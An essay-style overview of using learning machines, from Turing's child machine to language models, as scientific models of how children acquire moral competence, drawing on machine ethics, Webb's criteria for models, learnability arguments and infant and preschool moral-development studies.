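# Artificial agents as models of how moral competence is acquired

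## The question and its terms

Some researchers study how human beings come to tell right from wrong by building or examining machines that learn. The machine may be a robot, a small neural network or a program that predicts text. It serves as a scientific model, a system that people study in order to explain another. The target, or what the model is meant to explain, is how children come to judge and act well. The subject draws on developmental psychology, moral philosophy and machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can have moral capacities. Most work in machine ethics aims to make robots and software behave acceptably, and only part of it bears on children. The idea of educating a machine as one educates a child goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950).

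Suppose a four-year-old sees a boy at nursery school hit another child. An adult asks her whether that was all right, and she says no. The adult then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed hitting, and she says it would still be wrong. But she is happy to let the teacher decide whether children may eat snacks on the floor. She is drawing what psychologists call the moral/conventional distinction, treating some rules as binding whatever an authority says and others as dependent on authority or custom.

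Comparing a learning machine with this child raises three separate questions. One is whether the process by which the machine came to judge as she does helps explain the process in her. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, wrote that no solid cognitive or computational model yet existed of how people represent, activate and learn norms. The philosopher Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, had earlier noted a related gap for machines. He pointed out that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* leaves open how an artificial moral agent (a machine designed to make moral judgements or act on them) would develop, and asked whether anyone could give an account of its moral education comparable to the one people give for children.

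Another question is what the machine lacks. A program might distinguish rules against hitting from rules about snacks just as a child does, without ever having been hurt, felt sorry, or been fond of anyone. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, list emotions, a sense of self, awareness of what others feel, and consciousness as faculties that may be essential yet hard or impossible to simulate. Every model leaves something out, and an omission counts against the machine only if the missing faculty helps the child acquire moral competence.

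The remaining question is how building ethical machines might affect moral theory. The builders need theories they can program, and that need may change the theories. Allen and colleagues hold that anyone assessing a theory of what it is to be ethical must consider whether a computer program could implement it, because if no computer could, it is hard to see how the theory could be enough to guide a person. Sometimes that is a good reason to reconsider a theory. If no finite reasoner can work out every consequence of an act, humans can't either, so the difficulty existed before anyone tried to program the theory. But it would be a mistake to drop part of ethics merely because current learning systems can't accommodate it. The meaning of "moral" could also change. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* recalls Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people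 would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and describes how later research came to interpret thinking as a kind of computation. If "moral" similarly came to mean whatever a learning system can acquire, it would be true by definition that machines acquire morality.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A machine without feelings might still explain how a child sorts rules, and philosophers might still be led into bad theory by a machine that explained nothing about children.

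### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted a machine that could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program. Looking for a quicker method, he considered what produces an adult mind, and listed its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. An engineer could instead write a program for a child's mind and then teach the machine. Turing hoped this program would be short, because he pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would alter it and try again.

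Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined by their effects. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes repetition more likely. He noted that these definitions don't presuppose that the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

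He also saw that such signals can carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So the teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels, above all a language for giving orders. In one version of the machine, with logical inference built in, the store might hold the facts "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true". The machine derives the command from these two facts and starts the homework.

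Unlike the four-year-old, the child machine, if told that the teacher permits hitting, would conclude by the same two steps that hitting is permitted. Turing used the homework case as an illustration and was not writing about morals. His sketch also allows for a more independent pupil, because it gives propositions different kinds of status and lists statements from an authority separately from well-established facts. But he did not describe how a pupil would learn which of the teacher's statements not to treat as established facts.

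Turing also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. An engineer can accept this, but it is more of a problem for a scientist, because replacing one learner that nobody understands with another explains nothing until somebody works out how the new one learns.

### Rules put in and rules learned

The standard vocabulary for building moral machines is about twenty years old. In their 2005 paper *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches and argued that different strategies need different criteria of success.

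In top-down design, the engineer picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's, and encodes it in software, and the machine uses it to rank its options. This raises old philosophical problems. Allen and colleagues noted in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or recommend nothing, and that some require endless calculation because an act's consequences have no limit.

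In bottom-up design, the engineer supplies a way of learning and something to learn from. Wallach (2007) listed the sources of this approach as evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning and tuning a system until it works. He thought it would be hard to breed moral programs by artificial selection because nobody knows how to specify the survival of the "most moral". He also observed that machine learning had hardly addressed moral development at that time. *Why Machine Ethics?* calls a developmental approach perhaps the most practical route, but notes that the process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings. Stenseke's thesis also argues for the bottom-up route, provided that engineers attend closely to the human practices in which the machine will work.

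A hybrid starts with a framework of values from the designer, which learning then adapts to particular circumstances.

A machine can help explain how children acquire moral competence only through what it learns. If an engineer programs in the rule "hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says", the machine will give the same answer as a four-year-old, but this won't explain how she reached it. Still, a purely bottom-up design isn't necessarily the better model of a child. Wallach reports the view of evolutionary psychologists that at least some moral tendencies are inborn. If they are right, the child is herself a sort of hybrid, and her mind is much less blank than the notebook Turing compared it to. When a machine is used as a model of a child, each decision about what to build in is therefore a claim about what children are born with.

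### What moral competence consists of

Moral competence is the capacity to judge and act well for the reasons that make the judgement or act right. The psychologist Bertram Malle has drawn up a useful list of its components. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) lists four. *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (Malle, 2015) lists five because it separates norms from the vocabulary people use to express them.

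Norms come first because the rest of moral competence depends on them. Their vocabulary includes words for norms themselves ("fair", "obligation"), for breaches ("wrong", "reckless") and for responses to breaches ("blame", "forgive"). Malle doubts that a norm is just a kind of goal. A goal is a state the agent wants, while a norm involves what other people do and expect, and often conflicts with what the agent wants. The best evidence that children have grasped a norm therefore comes from situations in which they would rather break it.

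The next component is moral judgement and feeling, which covers verdicts about what is permissible, wrong or blameworthy and the reasoning and emotion that go into them. Decision and action are separate from judgement, because a four-year-old may judge that hitting is wrong and still hit her brother. Finally, moral communication is what people do after a breach, when they accuse, explain, make excuses, apologise and forgive.

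Malle presents these as competences that people expect of one another, and he allows that someone can have only some of them, or have them by degrees, as children do. This helps with the comparison, since we can ask which one a given machine is supposed to model. A program that only sorts sentences into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", for example, does not model action. But the list describes what a competent person can do more than why she does it. The word "because" in the definition adds a condition on why she does it. This condition separates competence from moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable judgements or behaviour, whatever brings them about.

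Two children may both say that hitting is wrong, one because the teacher smiles when she says it and the other because hitting hurts. Their performance is the same, and it will differ only when something changes, for instance when a new teacher smiles at the wrong things. An observer sees only performance and has to infer competence from how the answers vary across altered cases. Tests of language models raise the same problem. Much of the work in machine ethics aims only at performance. For Allen and colleagues, the engineering task is to get machines to act "as if" they were moral agents. They describe a Moral Turing Test in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one a person's and the other a machine's, and the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They concede that being indistinguishable from humans may be too low a standard.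 The test has a different weakness for the study of children, because it doesn't examine the reasons behind an action.

Moral responsibility is different from moral competence. Holding a person responsible means treating her as someone who can properly be blamed or praised, and philosophers commonly tie that to free will and consciousness. Malle turned to competence partly so that he could work without settling disputes about either. Adults credit the four-year-old with knowing that hitting is wrong but don't blame her as they would blame one another. Allen and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm might be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, and they think this blamelessness does little to protect whoever gets hurt. A machine could therefore be a good model of some part of moral competence without being responsible for anything.

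### Four ways a machine can learn

*Inference* here means Bayesian inference, in which the learner assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and revises those probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicts what it observes. Suppose one hypothesis is that hitting is wrong only if the teacher says so, and another is that hitting is wrong because it hurts. If a substitute teacher shrugs at a fight and the other children still protest, the second hypothesis becomes more probable because it predicted the protest better. Somebody has to supply the hypotheses, or a scheme for generating them, so much of the explanation can lie in what was supplied rather than in the learning.

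In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives *rewards* and penalties, and comes to favour the actions that were rewarded. Turing's two signals are an early description of this method. A machine that loses points for every blow will stop hitting. Nobody can tell from the change in behaviour alone whether it has learned that hitting is wrong or only that hitting loses it points.

In the labelled-cases approach, people collect descriptions of acts and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. A neural network, a web of simple units with adjustable connections, guesses the label for a case, and a training procedure shifts the connections slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can label new cases. Nobody has to state a rule, and it may be impossible to extract one from the trained network. Its judgments depend heavily on the moral opinions of whoever wrote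 the labels. Allen and colleagues mention a network for evaluating ethical decisions among the early contributions to machine ethics.

A language model is a neural network trained on text. In the first stage, called pretraining, it adjusts its connections to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of writing. People write constantly about promises, cruelty and blame, so a model that predicts well has to learn how people talk about them. In later stages, called post-training, developers shape how it answers, for example with sample answers and human ratings. In 2015, Malle proposed a similar approach for robots, which would constantly browse novels, conversations and films, get feedback on their inferences from large numbers of people online, and be taught through interaction. A four-year-old also learns a great deal from language, but she hears most of it from people in the room with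 her.

### Matching the four-year-old

Saying that hitting is wrong is the easiest part of matching this child. The machine must still judge hitting wrong when the teacher permits it. It must also accept the teacher's permission about the snacks, because a machine that treated every rule as fixed would get the hitting question right by accident. Its judgments must depend on harm, so that it accepts hitting a pillow but objects to pinching someone, even if nobody has ever mentioned pinching. If the machine can act, its conduct should also show some of this when a child has the toy it is trying to get.

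Malle suggests how a learner might identify norms that an authority cannot easily revoke, a feature he takes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel. Adults react more strongly to some breaches than to others, and a strong reaction marks a norm as important and therefore as a candidate for this group. An engineer could build a learner that uses this signal, but the signal is probably not enough by itself. A child who swears at her grandmother's table may get as sharp a reaction as one who hits, and a learner that relied only on the strength of the reaction would treat the two norms as the same kind.

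The standard for moral competence in an artificial agent should be one that a child meets. A child may be unable to explain why hitting is wrong, and some of what she says may only repeat what adults have told her. An agent with the same failings is, if anything, a better model of how children acquire moral competence.

How the machine acquired its competence also matters. Malle thinks a robot may need learning opportunities like those of human children, with repeated physical and communicative interaction in a human community, so that people would raise it rather than program it. He was considering what would make a robot competent, but the requirement is stricter for a model meant to explain how a child becomes competent, because the child's experience is part of what is being modeled. A program trained on more conversation than a thousand children ever hear could give all the answers a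 child gives, but its success would still not explain how the child learned to give them from so much less.

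## What it takes for a machine to be a model of moral learning

Researchers can use machines in ethics for at least four different purposes, and an objection to one use often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a program that learns from far more speech than a child hears may be a poor model of how children learn morality but still be useful.

Designers may want a machine that behaves acceptably, which need not involve learning. A nursery robot with padded arms and a low top speed never hurts anyone, but studying it would not help explain how children acquire moral competence.

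Researchers may want a machine that is itself a moral agent. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) requires such an agent to have intentional states (states that are about something, as beliefs are), to respond to moral reasons, and to be autonomous, but does not require consciousness. No artificial agent yet meets this standard. Gudmunsen values artificial moral agents partly because they would offer a non-human viewpoint that people could use to check their own biases. Designers would have little reason to make an agent built for that purpose copy human moral learning. It might also behave badly, as human moral agents do.

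A model of human moral learning can behave badly. If children of a certain age go through a phase of hitting and then denying it, a good model of them should go through the same phase, even though an engineer who wanted acceptable behaviour would call that a fault.

Finally, a machine can serve as an instrument. Suppose a psychologist runs ten thousand transcribed answers from children through a neural network to see which kinds of wrongdoing the children treat alike. The network may find a pattern nobody had noticed, but this doesn't make it a model of a child, just as measuring a fever doesn't make a thermometer a model of one. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) note that brain researchers use networks both as models of cognition and as statistical tools for finding signals in brain data. They criticize the field's tendency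 to reason in similar ways about networks it treats as models and networks it treats as black boxes.

### An agent that stops hitting

Suppose a programmer builds a simulated nursery in which a figure moves around and earns a point for every toy it picks up. If it hits another figure, the other figure drops its toy, but the first loses three points. After thousands of rounds, the first figure has stopped hitting. Is this a model of a child who learns not to hit?

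*Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) describes seven dimensions on which models of behaviour differ. Its examples are mostly robot versions of crickets, ants, lobsters and rats, but the dimensions also apply to models of moral learning.

A model's relevance depends on whether someone offers hypotheses about what its parts correspond to in the real learner. If an agent loses three points for hitting, the loss could stand for a scolding, the other child's tears, or being left out of the next game. Until the modeller picks one, the program isn't about children. Picking scolding yields the testable prediction that children whom nobody scolds for hitting will keep hitting.

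Researchers disagree about how close the mapping must be. *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), a commentary on Webb's article, requires every variable and mechanism to have a real counterpart, which would rule out the hitting program. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, accepts that targeting real animals is valuable but thinks models that deliberately depart from them can also be relevant to biology.

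A model's level is the kind of unit it is built from. The units in this program are actions and points. It does not represent nerve cells, which would be a lower level, or families, which would be a higher one. Rewriting the program as a neural network would lower its level without making it resemble children any more closely. Webb remarks that most robots controlled by neural networks have little to do with understanding biology.

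Generality is the number of real systems a model applies to. The program is simple, but Webb warns against inferring generality from simplicity. To find out whether it is general, somebody would have to try it on lying, on refusing to share, and on children brought up in different ways. If each case needed its own carefully chosen penalties, it would be hard to call the program itself general.

Abstraction concerns how much the modeller leaves out. Webb prefers leaving things out to idealising what remains. A two-wheeled robot is a crude model of an insect, but it still has to cope with friction and bumps. The hitting program leaves out the other child's pain, and it also idealises punishment by deducting exactly three points immediately after every hit. Real adults miss some blows and sometimes scold the wrong child, so a learner that depends on perfectly consistent and accurate punishment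 hasn't solved the problem a child faces.

Structural accuracy is how closely the model's mechanism matches the target's. The program stores a value for hitting and lowers it after each penalty. Children may do something similar, or they may stop hitting because they come to understand what it does to someone else. Webb distinguishes a mechanism that merely could be like the biological one from a mechanism we have stronger reasons to believe in, and so far the program's mechanism is of the first kind.

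Performance match is how closely the model's behaviour resembles the target's. The program and the child both stop hitting, so comparing them after the penalty is removed is more telling. If the program is still learning and still tries a blow now and then, it will start hitting again, because a blow still makes a toy available. The four-year-old still calls hitting wrong when the teacher permits it, although she might not act accordingly. The program therefore doesn't support the hypothesis that penalties alone explain her judgement. A mismatch can still be useful. Webb describes a robot that helped rule out the hypothesis that lobsters track a smell by comparing the concentration at their two antennules from moment to moment. The method failed when researchers ran it on the robot in the lobsters' own tank.

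A model's medium is what it is made of, such as software or a robot. In software, "hit" is a labelled action that the programmer has already distinguished from bumping, patting and pushing past. A robot with an arm would have to learn some of these distinctions itself, as a child does.

Webb asks modellers to state and justify the position they have chosen on these dimensions. She doesn't think there is one correct position.

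### Understanding by building

In developmental robotics, engineers build robots that acquire abilities gradually, as infants do, partly to understand infants. The method is called synthetic because researchers learn about a system by building one instead of taking one apart. Webb (2000), in *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?*, argues for using this method in biology. Researchers have since applied it to morality, for instance by building robots designed to develop empathy.

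Building a machine from a verbal theory exposes gaps in the theory. Webb quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's complaint that biology is full of verbal claims that some mechanism will produce some result "when in fact it won't". A programmer implementing the claim that children learn from other people's reactions that hitting is wrong must decide whose reactions count, how the learner tells anger from surprise, and which of its recent actions the reaction was about.

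Building a robot sometimes shows that a behaviour requires less than people thought. In one of Webb's robot crickets, a circuit of four neurons was enough to produce an apparent choice between sounds with different rhythms. Another group built a robot to study how desert ants take their bearings from polarised light. An earlier proposal was that the ant turns to scan the sky each time. The group found that the robot could determine its direction from the pattern of its sensors' output without turning, which gave biologists a new hypothesis about the ant.

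A working machine provides a how-possibly explanation, which shows that a process could produce an outcome but not that the target uses that process. This refutes the claim that the process couldn't produce the outcome. But a working machine always contains details that nobody believes are part of the target and that the engineer added only to make it run. Before crediting the theory, researchers have to check that the machine's success doesn't depend on those details. In *Robots can be (good) models* (2002), Webb acknowledged her commentators' worry that biorobotics had not reached some areas of biology and perhaps could not.

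### The learnability argument

Most of what a learning machine could teach anyone about children depends on one argument:

1. The machine acquires capacity C from input I by mechanism M.
2. I is no richer than a child's experience, and M has no more built in than a child has. So C is learnable from such input.
3. The machine's errors, its order of acquisition and its sensitivity to input match the child's. So M is a candidate for what children do.

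The argument is familiar from research on language. *Recurrent babbling* (2020) treats how much language a learner acquires as a function of the learner's complexity and the data it receives. The same function describes children and machines, so in principle a researcher can vary either the complexity or the data and observe how learning changes.

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that children hear too little to work out the rules of grammar unless part of the knowledge is innate. Their usual example is English questions. A child who hears "My walrus can giggle" and "Can my walrus giggle?" might conclude that speakers form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. Applied to "My walrus that will eat can giggle", this rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which is not English. The correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence, but the simpler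 one fits most of what children hear. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that intuitions about what children could learn may be unreliable, and that neural networks let researchers test them.

*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) describes a method in which the experimenter trains a machine on examples that fit two rules equally well, then tests it on cases where the rules give different answers. The paper reports that several kinds of network with no previous training on language failed to adopt the structural rule for questions.

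Asking children whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it serves the same purpose in morals. Teachers mostly forbid what hurts, so a child's ordinary experience at nursery school seldom shows whether hitting is wrong because the teacher forbids it or because it causes harm. There is also a parallel claim that moral rules are too intricate for children to learn from what they encounter.

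Warstadt and Bowman also recommend ablation, in which the experimenter removes one of the machine's advantages over children and sees whether it still learns. Suppose the experimenter deletes from the training data every statement that a rule would hold regardless of what an authority said, and the machine still answers as the four-year-old does. If the machine has no other advantage over her, children don't need to hear such statements to reach that answer.

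A machine's failure to learn would show much less than a success. It might have failed because it had no eyes or playmates, and the deleted statements might have made no difference. Warstadt and Bowman think successes are more informative in practice, since it is easier to take away a machine's advantages than to give it all of a child's. They add that showing that something can be learned doesn't show that people learn it. It might still be innate, because a creature born with the knowledge would have a head start over one that had to acquire it.

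This reasoning assumes that whatever the child has and the machine lacks can only help. Warstadt and Bowman state this assumption explicitly for grounding, a learner's contact with the things that words refer to. It is harder to defend for moral conduct, because some of what a child has makes behaving well harder. She wants the toy, loses her temper, and may have an older brother who hits and gets away with it. A machine that is never tempted has an easier task, so its lack of temptation should count as an advantage.

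### Whether it is the same capacity

The argument requires C to be the same in the machine and the child. Language researchers have a fairly good way to check this. Native speakers largely agree, without instruction, about which sentences are acceptable, so a tester can take two sentences that differ in one small respect and see whether a language model assigns the higher probability to the acceptable one. BLiMP, a widely used test of this sort for English, covers 67 types of contrast with a thousand pairs of each.

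People often disagree about morals, so somebody has to decide which answers count as right, and that decision partly determines what counts as moral competence. Even when everyone agrees, for example that children shouldn't hit each other at nursery school, two learners may both say that hitting is wrong when one is repeating a phrase and the other is responding to the harm.

It helps to choose a narrow capacity to model. For example, a machine and a child might really share the capacity to draw the moral/conventional distinction, but evidence that they do shouldn't be taken as evidence that they share the rest of moral competence.

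### Whether the input and the starting point compare

For language, researchers can at least count words. Warstadt and Bowman cite estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 3 to 11 million in another study. The standard collection of transcribed talk between parents and children in American and British English contains about 20 million words, roughly as many as an average four- or five-year-old has heard. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words, equivalent to some 20,000 years of human experience.

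Reducing the amount of training text made a large difference in the experiments that Warstadt and Bowman review. A language model trained on about 30 billion words scored no more than two percentage points below human accuracy in six of BLiMP's twelve categories. Similar models trained on 100 million words did so in at most two.

That gap seems to have narrowed since. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, says that networks can now master syntax from about as much language as a child hears in a few years, and can learn to connect words with objects from video recorded by a camera on one child's head. But he doesn't conclude that children lack innate knowledge of language, because he thinks the training environments and learning resources of networks and children are still poorly matched. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes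 claims about what is learnable in principle from claims about how children develop. A network's success with vast amounts of text doesn't directly contradict claims about how children develop. Even with equal amounts of text, human learning is more interactive and more closely tied to a body and its surroundings.

Word count would be a poor measure of moral experience. A child's input includes being hit, seeing a friend cry, and noticing that an adult who was angry a minute ago has calmed down. A machine trained on text gets none of this directly, but it may get essays that explain exactly why hurting people is wrong, which few young children have read. It isn't obvious which has the richer input, and the second premise depends on the answer.

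The premise also requires that the machine have no more built in than the child. Warstadt and Bowman offer a definition of innate advantage that applies here with little change. Let $L$ be a learner, $e$ a possible upbringing, $P(e)$ the probability of that upbringing, and $L(e)$ the way of judging that the learner ends up with. Let $H^*$ be the set of ways of judging that people would accept as competent. Then

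$$A(L, H^*) = \sum_{e \,:\, L(e) \in H^*} P(e)$$

A learner's innate advantage is the probability that it becomes morally competent, given a typical upbringing. $H^*$ is a set because competent people differ from one another.

The definition doesn't require the machine to start out blank. No learner does, since without some bias towards one generalisation over another it couldn't go beyond the examples it had seen. Being able to represent more kinds of rule also isn't always an advantage. A program that can consider only "wrong if forbidden" and "wrong if harmful" is very limited, but it has a better chance of finding the right rule than a program that must also consider millions of irrelevant ones.

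Warstadt and Bowman admit that measuring this quantity is impractical in machines and even harder in people. Researchers can therefore only make an informed judgement about whether a machine has more built in than a child, and the conclusion that C is learnable can be no firmer than that judgement.

### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

A machine that gives the same answers as a child doesn't necessarily work the way she does. Guest and Martin reconstruct the reasoning they find in brain research as the conditional that if a model's output correlates with human data, the model does what humans do. They doubt that anyone would accept this if asked directly. People do believe the converse, that if a model does what humans do, its output will correlate with theirs. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation on that basis is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding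 from a wet street that it rained, when somebody may have washed it.

Their illustration is two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time, though one is clockwork and the other digital. Opening the clockwork clock would not show anyone how the digital one works. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when very different mechanisms can perform the same function.

Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat success and failure differently. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers rarely conclude from this that the network is unlike a human being. They usually say that it needs different training or design. If failures don't count against a model, it is odd to let successes count so heavily in its favour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) follows Guest and Martin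 in reversing the order of inference. Other evidence should first make the network plausible as a cognitive model. Researchers should then expect it to behave like a human, and count it against the model if it doesn't.

It would be going too far to dismiss neural networks because they are made differently from brains. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that multiple realizability gives nobody grounds for denying that network modelling matters to psychology. A match is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the same match would be if some other mechanism were at work. Webb mentions Bayes' theorem as a formal defence of this kind of inference:

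$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not } M \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid M)}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Most ways of learning about hitting lead to the verdict that it is wrong, so that verdict is weak evidence for any of them. To use invented figures, if M would produce the child's answers with probability 0.9 and the rival mechanisms would do so with probability 0.6, a match multiplies the odds on M by only 1.5. But the machine might also make an unusual mistake that children make while learning. If M would produce this whole pattern with probability 0.9 and the rivals with probability 0.1, the match multiplies the odds by nine. The third premise therefore covers errors, order of acquisition and sensitivity to input as well as final answers.

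Modellers can spoil this evidence by adjusting the machine until it fits. The programmer of the simulated nursery could set the penalty so that the figure stops hitting after as many scoldings as an average child. The agreement would then show only that some penalty makes the program match the children. A fairer test would be to set the penalty using one group of children and then predict the behaviour of another.

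Knowledge of the real mechanism is evidence too, alongside behaviour. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, a comment on Webb's work, says that anyone who has such knowledge and still judges a model only by whether it behaves correctly is ignoring their better evidence. For moral learning, that means using what psychologists have found out about children's memory, attention and feelings when choosing M.

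Guest and Martin allow inference to the best explanation, provided there are good explanations to choose from. So it makes sense to build more than one machine. One could store penalties, another could track who gets hurt, and both could train on the same record of nursery life. The researcher would then look for situations where the two behave differently and find out what children do in those situations, at what age and after what experience.

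## What children acquire, and what is known of how

Researchers can check whether a machine matches children's errors, the order in which they learn and their sensitivity to input only where psychologists have recorded what children do. Dozens of studies agree on how preschool children judge simple rules, but the largest attempt to replicate the best-known experiment on babies failed, and few people have measured the moral experience children get at home.

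### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a puppet show in which a circle with eyes twice climbs halfway up a hill and comes back down. On its third attempt, another shape pushes it either to the top or to the bottom. Once the babies had lost interest in the show, an experimenter who didn't know which shape had helped and which had hindered put both within reach. All twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral shape and a neutral shape to a hinderer. The paper suggests that this capacity to evaluate others may be a foundation for moral thought.

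A baby might reach for the helper without evaluating anyone. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the helper and hinderer events also differed in ways unrelated to helping. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so babies may have liked the shape that went with bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin tested the bouncing against a social cue and concluded that babies' choices depended on whether the climber's eyes pointed towards its goal. Others have since proposed a neural-network account of the infant results.

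Meanwhile, other laboratories were having trouble reproducing the preference for helpers. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, cites a count in which only 37% of experiments by other researchers found it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to rule out the usual explanation for such failures, that the replicators had made mistakes in the procedure. They used videos from Hamlin's group and began testing only after Hamlin had approved their procedure. Sixteen of 32 infants reached for the helper. Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 did so with the same videos in their own laboratory.

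The largest test is ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents followed one preregistered plan. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, 2024) reports the results. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, where a character pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

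The original finding may have been a false positive, or this version of the show may have been a poor one. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a blog post by a member of the project, leaves both possibilities open, because the study tested many babies but used only one set of films, which some people thought ran too fast. According to the post, the second explanation isn't very comforting either, because it would mean that a group of experts tried to design a show that brings out the effect and couldn't.

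Defenders of an early moral sense appeal to the wider literature. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis covering 4,036 infants and many kinds of scene, puts the preference for kind or fair characters at 64% (confidence interval 61% to 68%). It detected no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests the true figure may be lower. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports experiments over video calls in which 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a dropped ball than at one that always took it away. When each puppet acted out of character one time in five, the preference became unreliable or vanished.

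The most surprising recent claim is that newborns prefer to watch helping rather than hindering. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-olds two looping films side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing it down. Fourteen of 18 looked longer at the helping. When the ball on the slope was inert, only six of 18 looked longer at the film in which it went up. In a repeat of the first test, without the inert control, 14 of 18 again looked longer at the helping. The researchers say they can't tell whether the preference is moral or merely social, since the babies may like any agent that moves in line with another.

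It would be odd for a preference to be this strong at five days and missing at six to ten months in nearly the same scene. Looking is an easier response than reaching, which may explain part of the gap, but the newborn result comes from groups of 18 babies and the result in older infants from 567. It would be premature to count a preference for helpers among the facts that a model must reproduce, and a modeller who builds one in is assuming an answer to a question that is still disputed.

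### Helping and protesting

The evidence is firmer once children can move about and talk. *Development of Moral Cognition* (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024) reviews studies in which children of 12 to 18 months pick up things an adult has dropped. At 18 months they also help other toddlers, and look concerned for someone they have seen harmed, even if the victim's face stays neutral. In one American study, a parent's praise and encouragement made infants more helpful on the next occasion, but only near the beginning of the second year. Many of the children in this research were white and lived in Germany or the United States.

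Children also start to enforce rules on others, which is harder to explain as a wish to please. In a 2008 experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, an adult showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a made-up game called daxing. A puppet then announced that it would dax and did something else. Many three-year-olds objected, although nobody had asked them to enforce the rules and they gained nothing by it. They often objected in general terms, saying that it doesn't go like that or that one mustn't do it. The two-year-olds objected less and seldom phrased their objections as rules.

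Three-year-olds also protest against harm. In a 2011 study by Vaish, Missana and Tomasello, they objected when a puppet started destroying something that belonged to an absent puppet, and they told the owner what had happened when it came back. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found in 2012 that three-year-olds objected to harm whoever did it, but objected to mistakes in a game mainly when the player belonged to their own group, as if outsiders might have other rules.

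### Rules that authority can't change

When a four-year-old says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, the child is answering one question from an interview that Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The interviewer also asks how bad the act is, why, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it or in another school or country. Children typically say that hitting is wrong everywhere and quite serious, because it hurts. When they object to eating a snack in the wrong place, they give the rule as the reason.

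Judith Smetana found this pattern in American preschool children in 1981. In 1990, she and Braeges studied when the distinction first appears. Two-year-olds did not make it. Shortly before three, children said that harmful acts would be wrong elsewhere too, and by about three and a half they also separated the two kinds of rule by whether an authority could change them. Religious children provide a severe test of the distinction, because the authority is God. Nucci and Turiel reported in 1993 that most Amish-Mennonite children thought that if God had made no rule about it, working on a Sunday would be all right but hitting would still be wrong.

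A simpler ability may appear earlier. In *18-month old humans discriminate moral violations from disobedient or unexpected events* (2023), Kassecker and colleagues showed every infant an actor tearing up a picture with a tool. Depending on what the infants had heard people say beforehand, the act was harmless and correct, harmless but done with the wrong tool, or harmful. Their pupils widened more at the harmful act than at the wrong tool, and they showed more signs of concern. So at 18 months infants react differently to harm and to mere disobedience, and can use what people say to tell them apart. But infants can't be asked whether the tearing would be fine if the teacher allowed it, which is the core of the distinction.

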